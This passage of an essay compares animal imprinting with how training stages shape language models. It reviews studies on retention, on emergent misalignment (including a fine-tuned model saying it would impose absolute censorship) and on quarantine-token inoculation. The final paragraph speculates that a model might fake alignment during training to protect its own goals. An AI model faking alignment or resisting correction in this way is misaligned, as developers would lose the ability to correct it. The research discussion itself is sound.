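Feng and colleagues came closest to the test that imprinting suggests, because they held the amount of data constant. They pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on general web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on text about chemistry to see how much they would forget about music. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

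In one experiment, researchers varied how much of the music text they included in pretraining, from none to all of it, then post-trained every model on music until it stopped improving. By then, the models were almost equally good at music. The researchers then trained them on chemistry, and the models whose pretraining included more music text kept more of their ability at music. Early exposure had already made that ability more durable, but the difference didn't show until the chemistry training.

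These models had been trained on different total amounts of music text, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text exactly once. They divided the texts between pretraining and post-training in different proportions. Models trained on more of the music during pretraining were worse at music before the chemistry training but better after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the extremes, since post-training makes a model good at a task and early exposure protects what it learns. The exact division depends on how much a developer values initial performance relative to how well it survives later training.

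This is better evidence for early exposure than the 61% in the alignment study, because neither quantity nor recency can explain it. Recency should have favoured the music text that came later. The researchers think that mixing music with general text leads a model to represent music in specialised features, which later training on something else is less likely to disturb. They found the same overall pattern in one-billion-parameter models and when post-training taught models to follow instructions.

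But early exposure in this experiment meant mixing the music into pretraining as a whole. The experiment did not test whether the first tenth of pretraining has a special influence, as a sensitive period would require. The model may have retained the music because it learned it alongside everything else. Knowing how to predict text about music is also not a disposition, and a tendency to be honest may not last for the same reasons.

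To test for a sensitive period, researchers could insert the same amount of text about AI into the first, middle or last tenth of pretraining, with several runs of each, and then give every model the same post-training and fine-tuning. If text in the first tenth had the most durable effect, networks would have something like the chick's early sensitive period. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of the last billion tokens outlasted midtraining, which suggests that later text might have the more durable effect.

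### A small change with broad effects

Changes late in training can also be large. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as code with security flaws, could make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment.

Tice and colleagues tried it on their four main models after post-training. They fine-tuned each on one of three sets of bad advice, about medicine, money or extreme sports, then asked it general questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

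All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of the three sets, and none of the pretraining versions did consistently better than the others. The model trained throughout on text about well-behaved AI was then fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. When it was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, its answer was that one should impose absolute censorship. Its good disposition had survived 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, so how well a disposition lasts depends heavily on the training that follows.

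A possible explanation is that pretraining has already given the model a representation of someone who behaves badly in general, and fine-tuning on bad advice shifts the model towards that representation without teaching it anything new about censorship or power. A model may switch quickly because it already has representations of both the old character and the new one, whereas a chick needs days with a second ball because it has to learn what the ball looks like.

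### Preparing a model for later harm

If representations from earlier training guide how a model generalises, developers might be able to prepare those representations in advance. O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), using a new token that stood for a "quarantine" mode. They gave the token its meaning during midtraining, by training the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine for research purposes and behave well otherwise.

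The researchers trained the model to hold conversations, then fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky advice with an instruction saying that it was in quarantine. They then tested it without the instruction. They hoped it would treat the bad advice as specific to quarantine rather than as a sign of how to behave in general.

This worked in part with a model of 120 billion parameters. Without the special midtraining, but with the same instruction, the model gave risky advice in 49% of tests and misbehaved in 41% of those on other subjects. After midtraining on a mixture of unsafe behaviours, the rates were 21% and 17%. The model still learned harmless features of the examples, such as answering in German or in capitals. Since the instruction alone had no such benefit, the meaning the token acquired in midtraining must have lowered the rates.

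The method did not work reliably with models of 30 billion or 550 billion parameters from the same family, and instructions similar to the quarantine instruction could bring the bad behaviour back. A simpler method, in which the developer tells the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, did as well or better. That method also relies on concepts from earlier training, because the model must already know what harmful advice is to attribute the examples to the instruction.

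Models can also recover from such changes. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, 2026) describes fine-tuning in terms of two opposing forces. The driving force comes from the new data, and the rebound force depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its range of outputs has become. In experiments that included emergent misalignment, models lost their alignment and then regained it faster when they were trained on the original kind of data again.

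Relearning was faster, so some effect of the earlier training must have survived. The chicks similarly went back to their first ball, but they did so after three days alone with neither ball in sight, whereas Huang's models had to be shown suitable data again. Tice and colleagues withdrew the only experiment described here in which a disposition seemed to return without the model being shown such data.

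### Training stages and stages of imprinting

The closest biological parallel to a language model may be the zebra finch, which learns what its parents look like weeks before it begins to court. During pretraining, a model learns how assistants, doctors and villains behave in text, and post-training then makes one of these patterns its usual way of responding. In both cases, the representation forms before the behaviour that uses it, and the second stage can strengthen or redirect an early preference.

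The experiments partly support this. O'Brien's quarantine token could limit the effects of bad advice only because midtraining had given it a meaning. In the study by Sam and colleagues, earlier safety material made it easier to tell safe from harmful text using the network's internal activity, but it did not always make ordinary replies safer. A network can evidently represent harm clearly without being disposed to avoid it, just as a chick can recognise an object without following it.

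A male finch's first courtship influences his preference far more than later ones do. If the parallel holds, a model's first post-training should also have more influence than the same training given later. To test this, researchers could train one group of models on data set A and then B, and another on B and then A. Bischof and Clayton used this design with finches, with females of two species in place of the data sets. None of the experiments above swapped the order of two post-training sets in this way.

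One objection is that a network, unlike a newly hatched chick, begins training with no drive that could become attached to a representation.

The best reply is that the drive could come from outside the network. In Byrnes's sketch, an inborn circuit supplies a teaching signal that attaches a reward to a learned concept. In post-training, the developers' examples and scores supply the signal, which attaches to a concept the model already has. The analogy then still covers what alignment researchers care about most, how a crude signal picks out one learned concept among many. This can go wrong, as in emergent misalignment, where examples meant to teach one kind of bad advice can attach to a concept of bad behaviour in general.

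This reply also weakens the analogy, because a finch's drive is part of the finch and keeps operating after the experiment ends, whereas the developers' signal stops when training does. What stays in the model may be only a set of habits. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce something more like a drive, since it rewards a model for reaching results by any method that works, but the studies of timing described here either left it out or did not test for lasting goals.

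The other objection is that a network's weights stay trainable, so it's hard to see what would make an attachment last. Developers can resume training at any time, and a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour. Constantinescu's models had a critical period only when the researchers imposed one.

This is a good argument against Lorenz's version of imprinting but a weaker one against the modern version, because chicks also stay trainable and can switch from one ball to another after three days. Developers also control plasticity through the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during pretraining, then returned to 0.000225 for midtraining before falling to zero. The final stage of post-training, on pairs of answers, used a rate of 0.000001. A high rate reopens learning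 somewhat as thyroid hormone did in older chicks, except that anyone with a copy of the weights can choose the rate.

A network might come to protect an attachment by itself once it trains on its own actions. In pretraining it can't avoid new material the way a chick avoids strange objects, but in reinforcement learning a disposition that keeps it from trying something also keeps it from being rewarded for it. A sufficiently capable model might go further and pretend to share its developers' aims during training, so that training leaves its own preferences alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that starts post-training with dispositions close to the intended ones would be less likely to pick up some other goal and then protect it by pretending. They haven't tested this, and their models are too small to show such behaviour.
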